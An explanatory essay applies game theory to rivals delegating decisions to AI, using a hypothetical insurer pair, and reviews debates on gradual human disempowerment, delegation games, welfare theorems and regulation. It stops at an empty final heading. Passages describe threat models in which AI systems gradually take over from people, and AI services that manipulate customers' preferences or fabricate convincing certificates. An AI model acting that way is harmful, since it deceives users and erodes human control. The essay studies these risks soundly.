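# Is Competitive AI Delegation a Social Dilemma or a Harmony Game?

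## What separates a social dilemma from a harmony game?

Delegation to artificial intelligence means letting an AI system make decisions or take actions that a person or organisation would otherwise handle. An insurer delegates when software settles claims without a claims handler, and a state delegates when an AI system responds to a cyberattack on its own. Restraint means keeping such decisions with people, or delegating fewer of them than one could. The principal is the person, firm or state for whom the AI acts. An AI system is aligned when it does what its principal wants, whether or not that is good for anyone else.

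Rivals often delegate to AI, and people disagree about the effects. Some see a social dilemma, in which each competitor gains by delegating but all end up worse off than if all had held back. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes a similar argument about the companies that build AI. Competition gives each company a reason to develop faster, and so to spend less on safety, even if all of them would prefer a more careful industry. Skeptics of the argument about delegation reply that a firm whose AI works as intended benefits itself and others, while a firm whose AI fails mostly hurts itself. If they are right, private and shared interests align, as in a harmony game, and nobody needs an agreement to hold back.

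In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, the pessimistic view describes a social dilemma and the skeptical view describes a harmony game. An observer can easily confuse the two because everybody may end up delegating in both.

### Four games and their payoff orders

Two hypothetical rival motor insurers, Ash and Birch, must each decide whether an AI system settles its claims (delegation) or its staff do (restraint). There are four possible outcomes: neither delegates, only Ash does, only Birch does, or both do. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one insurer, and to begin with, only the ranking of each insurer's four payoffs matters.

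Game theorists usually label one choice "cooperate" and the other "defect". A player gets R (the reward) when both cooperate and P (the punishment) when both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T (the temptation), and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). People who worry about a race to delegate count not delegating as cooperating. With those labels, R is what Ash gets when neither insurer delegates, and T is what Ash gets by delegating alone.

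The prisoner's dilemma has the order T > R > P > S. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, retells the story behind the name. The authorities hold two suspects and can prove only a minor charge. If both stay silent, both get a light sentence. If only one talks, that one goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both talk, both get a moderate sentence. Talking is each suspect's dominant choice, meaning that it is best whatever the other does, so both talk and serve longer than if both had stayed silent. In this game, delegation is the dominant choice for Ash and Birch, so both delegate, though both would prefer mutual restraint. Mutual delegation is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither insurer can gain by changing its own choice alone.

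*Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) extended the idea to any number of people with two conditions: each person gets more by defecting no matter what the others do, and everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect.

Swapping the two middle payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma turns it into deadlock, with the order T > P > R > S. Each insurer still most prefers to delegate alone, and delegating is still its best choice whatever the rival does, but both now prefer mutual delegation to mutual restraint. Oye's example is an arms race in which the United States and the Soviet Union both prefer racing to arms control. No treaty can help them, because no other outcome is better for both.

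In a stag hunt the order is R > T > P > S. A group of hunters has surrounded a stag. If all hold their places, all eat well. If one runs after a passing rabbit, the stag escapes, the runner eats lightly and the rest go hungry. No hunter has a dominant choice, because each wants to hold if the others hold and to run if the others run. The good outcome, where all hold, and the bad one, where all run, are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what the hunters expect of each other.

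*Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) gives two payoff orders for the harmony game, R > S > T > P and R > T > S > P. The study includes the game only to complete its map of payoffs, since the game involves no conflict. Cooperation is dominant and leads to everyone's favourite outcome. Oye's example is a world of pure economic liberals, who need no trade treaty because they believe that open trade is best for their own country even when other countries close their markets.

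| Game | Payoff order | What self-interested players do | How they fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both defect | Worse than if both had cooperated |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both defect | Better than if both had cooperated |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Match what they expect of the other | Best if both cooperate, worse if both defect |
| Harmony game | R > S > T > P or R > T > S > P | Both cooperate | Best possible for each |

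A player can choose well in a harmony game without knowing anything about the other player, so the game is a good check on whether a player has understood the payoffs. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) used it to test AI models that had also played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 almost always cooperated in the harmony game. Older models that answer without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o, cooperated less consistently, though the payoffs gave them no reason to defect.

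Payoff orders distinguish the two games more reliably than their names do, because "social dilemma" can be defined broadly enough to include some harmony games. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy et al., 2022) defines "generalized social dilemmas" by three conditions: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, a defector gets more than the cooperator it meets, and everyone always prefers the other player to cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt meet all three, but so does the harmony game with the order R > T > S > P, in which nobody has a reason to defect. The ordinary sense of "dilemma" also requires that choices that suit each participant leave all of them worse off than another available outcome.

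### A test with two numbers

Ranking four outcomes is awkward when the facts arrive as costs and savings. Two numbers do most of the work. Let g be an insurer's own gain from delegating, after the costs that fall on itself: salaries saved and claims settled faster, less the claims that the software pays by mistake. Let x be the spillover, what one insurer's delegation costs the other, for instance in customers who leave for lower premiums. If delegation helps the rival, x is negative. Count mutual restraint as zero for both. The payoffs, with Ash's first in each cell, are then:

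| | Birch restrains | Birch delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash restrains** | 0, 0 | −x, g |
| **Ash delegates** | g, −x | g − x, g − x |

If Birch restrains, Ash gets 0 by restraining and g by delegating. If Birch delegates, Ash gets −x by restraining and g − x by delegating. Delegating changes Ash's payoff by g in both cases, because the spillover Ash suffers depends only on Birch's choice. The sign of g therefore determines what both insurers do, and the sign of g − x determines whether mutual delegation is better for them than mutual restraint.

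The game is a prisoner's dilemma exactly when the two signs differ, that is, when g lies between 0 and x.

With g = 7 and x = 10 (in millions a year, say) both insurers delegate and each ends at 7 − 10 = −3, although each could have had 0. With g = 7 and x = 6 they behave in exactly the same way and each ends at +1. Other values give other games:

| g | x | What both do | Result for each | Mutual delegation would pay | Game |
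|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | Delegate | −3 | −3 | Prisoner's dilemma, too much delegation |
| 7 | 6 | Delegate | +1 | +1 | Deadlock |
| 7 | −5 | Delegate | +12 | +12 | Harmony game, everyone delegates |
| −2 | 4 | Restrain | 0 | −6 | Harmony game, nobody delegates |
| −2 | −5 | Restrain | 0 | +3 | Prisoner's dilemma, too little delegation |

People who worry about AI races tend to overlook the bottom row. If Ash's fraud-detection system would drive fraudsters out of the whole market, Birch would share the benefit. But Ash may find that the system costs Ash more than it saves Ash and decide not to use it, and Birch may reason the same way. Here g = −2 lies between 0 and x = −5, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, like the top row, and the remedy is more delegation.

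The reasoning goes back at least to Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. Schelling called the effect of one person's choice on another's payoff the "externality" and its effect on the chooser's own payoff the "internality". In a prisoner's dilemma, the two effects oppose each other, the externality is larger, and each effect keeps the same direction whatever the other person does. This is the condition above, with x as the externality and g as the internality.

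His opening example suggests asking real competitors whether they would welcome a rule that binds everyone, themselves included. Professional hockey players at the time went without helmets, and one told *Newsweek* that "if the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them". Competitors who would welcome such a rule prefer mutual restraint to what they have. Ash would vote for such a rule with x = 10 and against it with x = 6.

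Behaviour alone does not show whether firms face a social dilemma or a harmony game. Oye relays advice from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that an analyst who sees conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest, and one who sees cooperation should first suspect harmony. Oye compares this to telling medical students who hear hoofbeats to think of horses before zebras. Two insurers that race to delegate may be trapped, or they may be getting what they want. Telling which requires estimating x, which does not appear in the accounts of the firm that causes it.

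### Deadlock with the labels swapped

Calling restraint "cooperation" was a choice of words. *Classification by decomposition* (Böörs, Wängberg and colleagues, 2021) treats two games as strategically equivalent if renaming the actions turns one into the other. Schelling made a similar point about either-or choices whose options have no names. We can say that one option helps others or that the alternative harms them, and we can't choose between these descriptions until we decide which option is the status quo.

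If we instead call delegation the cooperative choice in the case g = 7 and x = 6, mutual cooperation gives each player +1 and mutual defection gives each 0. Cooperation is dominant, since delegating adds 7 to a player's own payoff whatever the rival does. The sum of the two payoffs is also highest when both delegate, at 2, compared with 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Each player's best choice therefore leads to the best joint outcome, and the renaming has turned deadlock into a harmony game. This fits de Melo and colleagues' description of their harmony game, in which cooperation is strictly dominant and leads to the only efficient equilibrium ("efficient" meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another).

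The relabelled game does not fit the payoff orders in the earlier table, though. After the swap the order is S > R > P > T, because Ash still does best by delegating alone, which gives it 7 instead of the 1 it gets when both delegate. In both textbook orders, R comes first. The relabelled game also fails the condition of McAvoy and colleagues that each player always prefers the other to cooperate. Ash prefers both insurers delegating to neither doing so, but would prefer even more that Birch held back. Only a negative x makes Ash prefer that Birch delegate too. With g = 7 and x = −5, Ash gets 12 when both delegate and 7 when it delegates alone.

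A firm's complaints about a rival's AI show only that x is positive. A firm in deadlock may lobby hard for limits on its competitor's systems, then withdraw its support once the draft law also covers its own.

Böörs and colleagues offer a way to measure how much rivalry a game contains. They split every two-player game into a part in which both players get the same payoff and a part in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The shared part of each outcome is the average of the two payoffs. When Ash alone delegates, the average is (g − x)/2, and what Ash gets beyond it is (g + x)/2, at Birch's expense. The two terms add up to g, so they break Ash's motive for delegating into a common interest and a contest:

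- With x = 10 the common interest is −1.5 and the contest +8.5. The insurers' shared interest argues against delegating, and the contest overrides it.
- With x = 6 the common interest is +0.5 and the contest +6.5.
- With x = −5 the common interest is +6 and the contest +1.

Böörs and colleagues place the border between the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock where the two matching outcomes are equally good, which here is g = x. A small move across that border changes the game's classification but barely changes the players' motives. A market with x = 6 counts as a harmony game, even though more than nine tenths of Ash's incentive to delegate comes from what it takes from Birch. Anyone whose estimate of x may be off by a few million cannot tell which game the insurers are in.

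### When the gain depends on the rival

The test assumes that Ash gains the same g whether or not Birch delegates, but often it will not. Suppose customers dislike dealing with software, so an insurer that delegates alone loses 1. Once its rival has delegated and cut premiums, however, delegating improves its position by 4, because it can match the lower price. The rival's delegation still costs an insurer 10. Ash then gets 0 if neither delegates, −1 if it delegates alone, 4 − 10 = −6 if both do, and −10 if only Birch does. These payoffs have the same order as in a stag hunt. Neither insurer wants to delegate first, but each wants to delegate if the other does, so one credible rumour that Birch plans to delegate could lead both to do so and leave each with −6 instead of 0.

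The good outcome in a stag hunt may also be mutual delegation. For example, two insurers' AI agents might settle disputed claims with each other in minutes but be useless when only one insurer has them. If the gain from delegating is instead positive while the rival restrains and negative once the rival has delegated, a positive spillover cost makes the game chicken, in which each insurer wants to be the only one that delegates.

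Schelling's hockey players show how hard it can be to tell a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma. Some believed that a helmet makes a player less efficient. That disadvantage stays the same however many others wear one, which points to a prisoner's dilemma. Others feared ridicule, which would fade as helmets spread, and that points to a stag hunt. The remedy depends on which game is being played. A stag hunt may need only a temporary intervention, after which the good outcome holds by itself, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the temptation to defect lasts until the payoffs change.

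### More than two rivals

With several competitors, delegation is a harmony game only if x covers the combined loss to all of them. Suppose ten insurers each gain 7 by delegating, and each one's delegation reduces every other insurer's payoff by 2. If all ten delegate, each loses 18 because of its nine rivals and ends at 7 − 18 = −11. With only two insurers, the same numbers would give a harmony game, and each would end at 7 − 2 = 5.

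Schelling asked how large a group must be for its members to benefit from restraint even if no one outside the group restrains. In this market, the answer is five. Each member gives up 7 but avoids a loss of 2 from each of the four others, or 8 in all, for a net gain of 1. The five insurers that restrain therefore end up at −10 each instead of −11. The five that keep delegating do better, at −1 each, because they benefit from the others' restraint and keep their own gain from delegating. Schelling expected the members of such a group to resent the free riders.

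### Whether to delegate, and how much

So far each insurer has faced a yes-or-no choice. Schelling deliberately limited his analysis to such choices. Askell and colleagues also treat responsible development as yes-or-no for convenience, though they note that it comes in degrees. Delegation does too, since an insurer can let software settle small windscreen claims and keep injury cases for its staff.

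The simplification can hide a dilemma. Suppose Ash hands over the easiest claims first, so that each further batch brings it less than the one before. If s is the share of claims that the AI settles, let Ash's own gain be 14s − 7s² and the cost to Birch 6s, and let the same hold the other way round. At full delegation the gain is 7 and the spillover 6, the numbers that made a harmony game above. The steps in between look like this when both insurers delegate the same share:

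| Share of claims delegated by both | Own gain | Cost from the rival's delegation | Net result for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 3.06 | 1.50 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 5.25 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 6.56 | 4.50 | 2.06 |
| 100% | 7.00 | 6.00 | 1.00 |

Each insurer gains by delegating more, all the way up to 100 per cent, so both delegate fully and each gets 1. At 50 per cent each would get 2.25, and the best common share is about 57 per cent, where each gets 2.29. Suppose the insurers choose between half and full delegation instead of between none and full. An insurer that moves from half to full gains 1.75, while its rival loses 3. Because the gain is positive but smaller than the rival's loss, this choice is a prisoner's dilemma, even though the choice between none and full looked like a harmony game.

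Comparing only full delegation with none can also mislead in the opposite direction. If full delegation lowers the rival's payoff by 10, and partial delegation lowers it proportionately less, both insurers end up at −3 when they delegate fully. Delegating a quarter as much would still leave each 0.56 better off than not delegating, so the dilemma does not justify banning delegation altogether. Schelling made this point about a scheme to reduce traffic. If drivers must leave the car at home two days in five, most of the improvement may come from the first day, and the second may do them more harm than good.

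The test therefore always applies to a pair of options. The questions of whether insurers should use AI at all and whether they should remove the last people from the claims department can have different answers in the same market and year.

### Whose losses count

So far Ash and Birch have been identical, so they have gained or lost together. Suppose instead that Ash gains 7 by delegating and costs Birch 4, while Birch, a smaller firm, gains 3 and costs Ash 1. If both delegate, Ash ends at +6 and Birch at −1. The total, +5, is higher than for any other combination of choices, so by that standard the market is in harmony, even though Birch would have preferred that neither delegate. Oye's standard is stricter. If even one party prefers mutual defection, as Ash does here, coordination cannot make both better off, and he classes the case as an asymmetric deadlock. Neither standard is wrong.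 The first suits a regulator who adds up profits, but the second matters to a trade association that needs every member's signature. Schelling warned that such totals may mean little when people differ in how much the same harm matters to them.

Payoffs also depend on how players value their outcomes. Mengesha, Sun and Roy (2025), in *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms*, give the example of farmers who share an irrigation system. With the same water supply, farmers who trust one another may each maintain the system as long as the others do, while distrustful farmers face a commons dilemma and costly monitoring. In their model, some populations settled into cooperative coordination and others into a prisoner's dilemma, even with identical material payoffs, depending on how strongly people disliked risk and loss. The model has not yet been tested against field data, but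 it gives reason for caution about estimating g and x from financial figures alone, because an insurer that strongly fears falling behind may treat a modest spillover as a threat to its survival.

The game can also affect people who make no choices in it. Askell and colleagues mention Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the company's own customers. A policyholder whose valid claim Ash's software refuses is in a similar position. That loss enters g only if the law or the fear of losing customers makes Ash pay for it. Otherwise, two insurers can be playing a harmony game while the policyholder bears the loss.

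## Why do some argue that aligned delegation benefits everyone?

Any argument for harmony depends on a claim about g or x. Some people argue that aligned AI, which faithfully serves its principal, should raise g and may also help rivals settle their conflicts. Economists have a theorem under which prices deal with x. Others think firms do harm mainly because they misjudge the consequences, so a well-informed firm would avoid dangerous delegation out of self-interest. These arguments are independent, and each faces a different difficulty.

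### Handing decisions to aligned AI

Tom Davidson, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, argues for trusting alignment in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes that Davidson calls "very rough". They respond to *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, even if no AI tries to seize power. Davidson objects that the paper treats handing decisions to AI as a loss in itself. In Davidson's view, people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and an AI that wanted what they want but understood more could increase their control over events. Davidson compares leaving people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and thinks that refusing to hand over to aligned AI could be "a grave mistake".

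Davidson argues that people could lose their wages and still have an income. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, because owners can quickly build more computing power and run more copies. They would then have nothing left to save. If the AIs earn more than that, governments can tax the income at over 50 per cent and give the revenue to people. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* makes the related argument that, with equally good AI investment advisers, everyone earns the same rate of return and so keeps roughly the same share of a growing total. Someone who starts with nothing would still have no share, though, and Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people would own much capital.

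Davidson also expects leaders to recognize when their current course will end badly because, if researchers have solved alignment, truthful AI advisers can warn them. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and Davidson thinks they are probably playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which restraint can be stable.

Repetition can help Ash and Birch sustain restraint. Suppose g = 7, x = 10, and the two insurers choose again every year. Each restrains until the other delegates, then delegates in every later year. An insurer that delegates first gains 7 this year and loses 3 in every later year. If it values next year's money at a fraction d of this year's, those later losses are worth 3d/(1 − d) today, which is more than 7 when d is above 0.7. So restraint holds if both insurers care enough about the future, and in general the threshold for d is g/x.

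The calculation assumes that Birch notices at once. If Ash can delegate secretly for two years before Birch responds, d must be above about 0.84. Davidson considers a version of this problem while trying to make the best case against the notes' conclusion. One country's AI might need to inspect all of another country's AI training data and code to check that the other AI will keep a commitment, and the other country may refuse to show them. Repetition also fails if the first to delegate gains a decisive lead, because there is then no next round in which to punish it.

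Davidson still forecasts a strong concentration of economic power and does not predict that everyone would do well. Davidson claims only that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is perhaps ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This supports harmony among principals who already own capital and control AI, but gives everyone else much less reason to expect to benefit.

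### Aligned to whom?

Jan Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's notes that the argument depends on whom the AI serves. If the US government runs on AI systems that serve it as an institution, the state may end up with no human really in charge, only officials who rubber-stamp decisions. If the systems serve one person, such as the president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. Kulveit's analogy is the British tax authority, which collects revenue in the name of a King who now has little say over it. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI aligned to a state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

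Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit accepts that disempowerment would require misalignment if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, but not if it means, roughly, doing what the developer wants and approves. In the second sense, an aligned claims system at Ash does not protect a policyholder with a valid but expensive claim. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. The question then becomes whether many faithful representatives can reach a good outcome together.

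Kulveit gave a similar reply to the argument about capital, pointing out that property rights and taxes need a state to enforce them, so people who live off capital or transfers rely more heavily on the state. A commenter answering on Kulveit's behalf added that people who lose their savings can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. The same commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers. Davidson took this as a reason to expect wealth to concentrate among the humans who can invest, but it gives AIs no advantage over those humans.

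Another of the paper's authors doubted that a small elite would coordinate. A leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for their AI taking over afterwards. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the rest, because anyone who wants influence later has to keep up now. Cooperation also requires bargaining, with "no clearly correct way to split the proceeds". With g = 7 and x = 10, Ash and Birch each gain 3 by moving from mutual delegation to mutual restraint. But Ash could propose to keep its software for windscreen claims while Birch gives up AI entirely, and Birch would still gain if this exception reduced its payoff by less than 3. Birch could propose the reverse, and both may keep delegating while they hold out for their own version.

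The same author's main worry was that safe systems would perform much worse than unsafe ones. Competitors might then refuse to use aligned AI even after researchers had learned to build it. Davidson's argument assumes aligned delegation, but with such a large performance gap, choosing the aligned system would itself be the cooperative move in a prisoner's dilemma.

David Duvenaud, also an author of the paper, has said the disagreement depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He is not certain which is true. Several small states in an arms race might send AI diplomats who negotiate a settlement. Or the diplomats might race to make binding threats, and the states with weaker diplomats might reject any complicated power-sharing deal for fear of losing out later. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud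 put the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80 per cent, and argued that faithful AI alone would not prevent this. That figure and Davidson's tenfold ratio are personal judgements, and neither comes from a model of how hard coordination would be.

### Faithful agents in a bad game

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models principals who each hand all their choices to one AI agent. The agents play a game whose outcome matters to the principals. The paper distinguishes control problems, where an agent fails to act as its principal wants, from cooperation problems, where the agents work badly together even if each serves its own principal.

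Their opening example has two self-driving cars, each of which can take the motorway or a road along the beach. The cars care about speed and comfort, and their passengers have tastes of their own:

| First car | Second car | Payoffs to the cars | Payoffs to the passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway | Beach road | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beach road | Motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
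| Beach road | Beach road | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

The motorway is the better choice for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and the passengers get 2 and 3. If each car is instead given its own passenger's payoffs, the first never does worse by taking the beach road, and the second never does worse by taking the motorway. If they choose those roads, the passengers get 4 and 6, the highest payoff available to each. In this example, aligning the cars with their passengers solves the problem, much as Davidson hopes.

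It does so because the passengers' interests happen to be compatible. Sourbut and colleagues also proved that when interests aren't compatible, the principals can lose almost the whole range of possible welfare, even if every agent is perfectly faithful and competent. This happens in some games with two players and two actions that have only one equilibrium. The two insurers' game is an example when g = 0.1 and x = 10. Each faithful agent delegates to gain 0.1, and each insurer ends at −9.9, when it could have had 0. The best payoff in that game is 0.1 and the worst is −10.

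So faithful agents are not enough for good outcomes. But the proof gives no reason to think the AI causes the conflict. Every principal in the model has already delegated, so the model can't compare delegation with restraint, and two people playing the same game for themselves would face the same conflict. The game is also played only once, whereas Davidson relies on repetition. Sourbut and colleagues say that good outcomes in general also require agents to have compatible goals and be able to work together despite their remaining differences.

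In the two-number test, alignment mainly changes g, and raising g can leave both insurers worse off. Suppose x is 10. If the software is unreliable enough that g = −2, both insurers restrain and each gets 0. Better alignment might raise g to 7, in which case both delegate and each gets −3. Mutual delegation beats mutual restraint only when g exceeds 10, so at g = 12 each gets +2. Partial success at alignment can therefore create a dilemma that complete success would remove. Alignment may also change the spillover, x, because an AI that makes fewer mistakes may harm fewer bystanders but take more customers from the rival.

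### What markets can promise

The case for markets does not require rivals to negotiate. Under certain assumptions, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient (the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics). A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which supply meets demand while everyone buys what suits them best. It is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which is how "efficient" was used earlier for the harmony game.

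To prove this, suppose another arrangement made some people better off and nobody worse off. Those who gain must receive goods they couldn't afford at market prices, or they would have bought them already. Everyone else must receive goods worth at least as much as what they have now, because otherwise they could have bought something better with the money left over. The new arrangement would therefore cost more at market prices than the old one. But profit-seeking firms already produce the most valuable output that the economy's resources allow, so nobody could supply the goods.

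Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, extended this to economies in which AI systems choose on people's behalf. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) In the model, people value ordinary goods and also rights that affect their autonomy, against a background of institutions such as liability law. The AI delegate's own welfare doesn't count, and its principal pays for whatever it uses. Perrier proved that market outcomes remain efficient under seven conditions:

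| Condition, in plain words | What could break it |
|---|---|
| Before trade begins, it is settled whose welfare counts, including any AI's | Neither rivalry nor unpriced harm by itself |
| Every right that matters to someone's welfare has a price, an owner or legal protection | Unpriced harm, such as a lost chance to appeal to a human |
| Each AI delegate wants what its principal wants, or the principal bears the cost of the difference and still gets choices it would have made | Misaligned AI |
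| Nobody can manipulate other people's beliefs or preferences without compensation or regulation | Unpriced harm, which rivalry for customers can encourage |
| Buyers can verify and pay for quality, origin, liability and alignment | Harm that buyers cannot see, for instance from convincing fakes |
| Everyone takes prices as given and chooses the best they can afford | Rivalry between a few large firms |
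| Welfare changes smoothly, and some small change could always make a person better off | Neither rivalry nor unpriced harm by itself |

Alignment is one of seven conditions, and for it Perrier also gives a bound on the principal's loss, which holds when welfare and the delegate's goal can be measured on the same scale. If the delegate misjudges the worth of any affordable option by at most 1 million, its principal loses at most 2 million, because the delegate can overrate its own pick by 1 million and underrate the best option by the same amount. Small misalignment therefore does little damage to the principal, but the bound doesn't cover losses to anyone else.

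Rivalry most directly violates the price-taking condition, which requires each participant to be too small for its own decisions to change the market price. A wheat farmer nearly meets this condition, but two insurers that share a market don't, and neither do a handful of AI companies or two states. States in an arms race may not have a market price between them.

Unpriced harm violates more of the listed conditions. Perrier imagines a firm that sells a useful AI service and also shapes its customers' attention and preferences. The service can be cheap and its market can clear while customers lose more through manipulation than they gain from the low price. In another of Perrier's examples, AI makes fraudulent certificates so convincing that buyers can't tell them from authentic ones, and both sell at the same price. The classical theorem already rules out ordinary spillovers, such as pollution.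 In Perrier's model, a person's welfare depends only on their own goods and rights and on public institutions, so a neighbour's purchases can't harm them directly.

Perrier is explicit that when a condition fails, the market loses its guarantee of efficiency but isn't necessarily inefficient. A market with a few large firms may still work well, but anyone who claims it does needs evidence about that market and can't rely on the theorem.

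Some of Birch's losses aren't unpriced harm. If Birch loses 10 million because Ash charges lower premiums, policyholders gain, and their gains are included in the theorem. In a market with many small insurers, this loss would be a normal part of competition. If Birch loses the money because Ash's software sends it fraudulent claims, no price covers the damage. The insurers' payoff table shows the same loss in both cases.

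Even when every condition holds, an efficient outcome may not benefit everyone. In the earlier case of unequal insurers, mutual delegation is efficient because every alternative hurts one of them, yet it leaves Birch at −1. Perrier also compares only arrangements that share the same institutions, so the theorem doesn't show whether a different liability law or a legal limit on delegation would make everyone better off. The argument over restraint is often about such laws.

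### Ignorance instead of conflict

Barnes (2024), in *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a donor guide from the charity Founders Pledge, compares AI companies to chemical firms that pollute rivers. The companies take the profits while society bears the harm, and competition worsens the problem. Matthew Barnett disagreed in a comment of 24 June 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that a developer whose AI causes a global catastrophe suffers along with everyone else, so it is unclear that fully rational and informed developers would have any incentive to race dangerously. Barnett grants that AI, like any technology, has negative externalities, but he sees the main trouble as a "knowledge problem" in which developers may act unwisely because nobody can easily predict what wide use of AI will do over decades.

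In the insurers' market, ignorance means that a firm is wrong about its own g. A conflict of interest means that it knows g perfectly well and ignores x. The two can look identical from outside, so it helps to ask what the insurers would do if they learned the truth:

| g as both believe | True g | x | What both do | Result for each | If both learn the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −2 | 4 | Delegate | −6 | Both restrain and get 0 |
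| 7 | 7 | 10 | Delegate | −3 | Nothing changes |
| −2 | 7 | 10 | Restrain | 0 | Both delegate and get −3 |

In the top row, a good study of what claims software really costs is enough to solve the problem, because each insurer then has its own reason to stop using it and needs no promise from the other. The middle row is a prisoner's dilemma, and research on g doesn't help there because neither insurer is mistaken about g. The bottom row shows that information can do harm, since the insurers were better off while they underrated the software.

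The remedy for conflict is a tax or a rule. If the tax equals the spillover, each insurer pays 10 for delegating when x = 10, which turns a gain of 7 into a loss of 3, so both hold back. When x = 6, the tax is 6 and each still gains 1 by delegating, so both go ahead, as they should. To set the tax, the regulator needs to know only x. Barnett likewise proposes taxes or similar regulation if the problem is externalities, and investigation of how AI will affect the world if the problem is ignorance.

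Barnett's claim about shared risk needs a further step, because a developer can suffer from a harm without bearing all of it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) model a single developer who suffers from its product's side effects exactly as each household does. Suppose a licence is worth 100 to its user, the developer can charge the full 100, and each licence sold does 1 worth of harm to each of 1,000 people. The developer gains 100 and loses 1, so it sells, while the public loses about 1,000. This choice is bad for society even though the developer knows all the facts and faces no competitor.

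With these numbers, Barnett would be right if the harm per person were above 100, because the developer would then lose more than it gained by selling. If the harm is between about 0.1 and 100, the developer sells even though society would be better off if it didn't. Shared risk therefore restrains a developer only when its own share of the harm outweighs its own gain. Even a catastrophe that would reach everybody may not restrain it, since a small probability of a terrible loss can matter less to the developer than a large and likely profit.

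Ignorance and conflict can also occur together, and then the simple remedies interfere with each other. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers expect less harm to others than the rest of society does, and that the regulator can't observe their beliefs. If the regulator charges for damage afterward, an optimistic developer expects a small bill, so the charge does too little to restrain it. An advance tax based on expected damage can correct the decision on full release but may cause too much experimentation beforehand.

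The proposed solution combines information with rules. The regulator either approves the system or requires a trial with a set number of users. After the trial, it permits full release or orders withdrawal. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority set up such trials for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have followed. Regulators have also restricted self-driving cars to certain areas while collecting evidence about them.

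Learning by trial requires enough time to learn and the ability to reverse a deployment. Barnett expects developers to have time, because AI abilities grow step by step and each generation of systems provides evidence about how to align the next. Barnett is less hopeful about reversal, and thinks that society could no more undo the wide use of AI than it could undo the internet or electricity. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a developer can withdraw its product after the first period and that the product then does no further harm. That may be true of a trial in which Ash's software settles a few hundred claims, but once Ash has dismissed its claims staff, switching the software off leaves nobody to settle claims.

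## Who pays when a delegated AI fails?

In the licensing example, the developer bore only about a thousandth of the harm it caused. Skeptics expect real firms to bear far more, because a firm whose AI fails can lose customers, pay damages and forfeit its licence. If those losses equal the whole harm, the skeptics are right that careless delegation mainly hurts the delegator. So far, some delegators have borne nearly all of the harm from their AI's failures, while others have borne little of it.

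### Customers, courts and regulators

Askell and colleagues describe several pressures that are supposed to make a company bear the costs of its product's failures. Customers who know how safe a product is will avoid a dangerous one or pay less for it, and news of failures damages the seller's reputation. Injured people can sue. Regulators can fine the company or keep its product off the market. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety, perhaps because regulation, lawsuits and customers already make them bear much of the cost of a dangerous drug.

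Askell and colleagues expect all of this to work less well for AI. Few customers can judge the safety of a complex machine-learning system, just as few airline passengers can judge aviation software. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor plan if one failure could be catastrophic. Companies may misjudge their own systems, and regulators know even less about them. A company that dislikes a country's rules can also often move. Some of the harm falls on outsiders. For example, a biased tool for assessing defendants awaiting trial hurts them more than the court that bought it. Other harms, such as declining trust in online sources, are too spread out to trace to one company.

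Much of this also applies to a company that only uses AI. Ash's customers don't find out how its claims software treats people until they have an accident, which may be years after they chose Ash for its low premium.

### Robotaxis and news feeds

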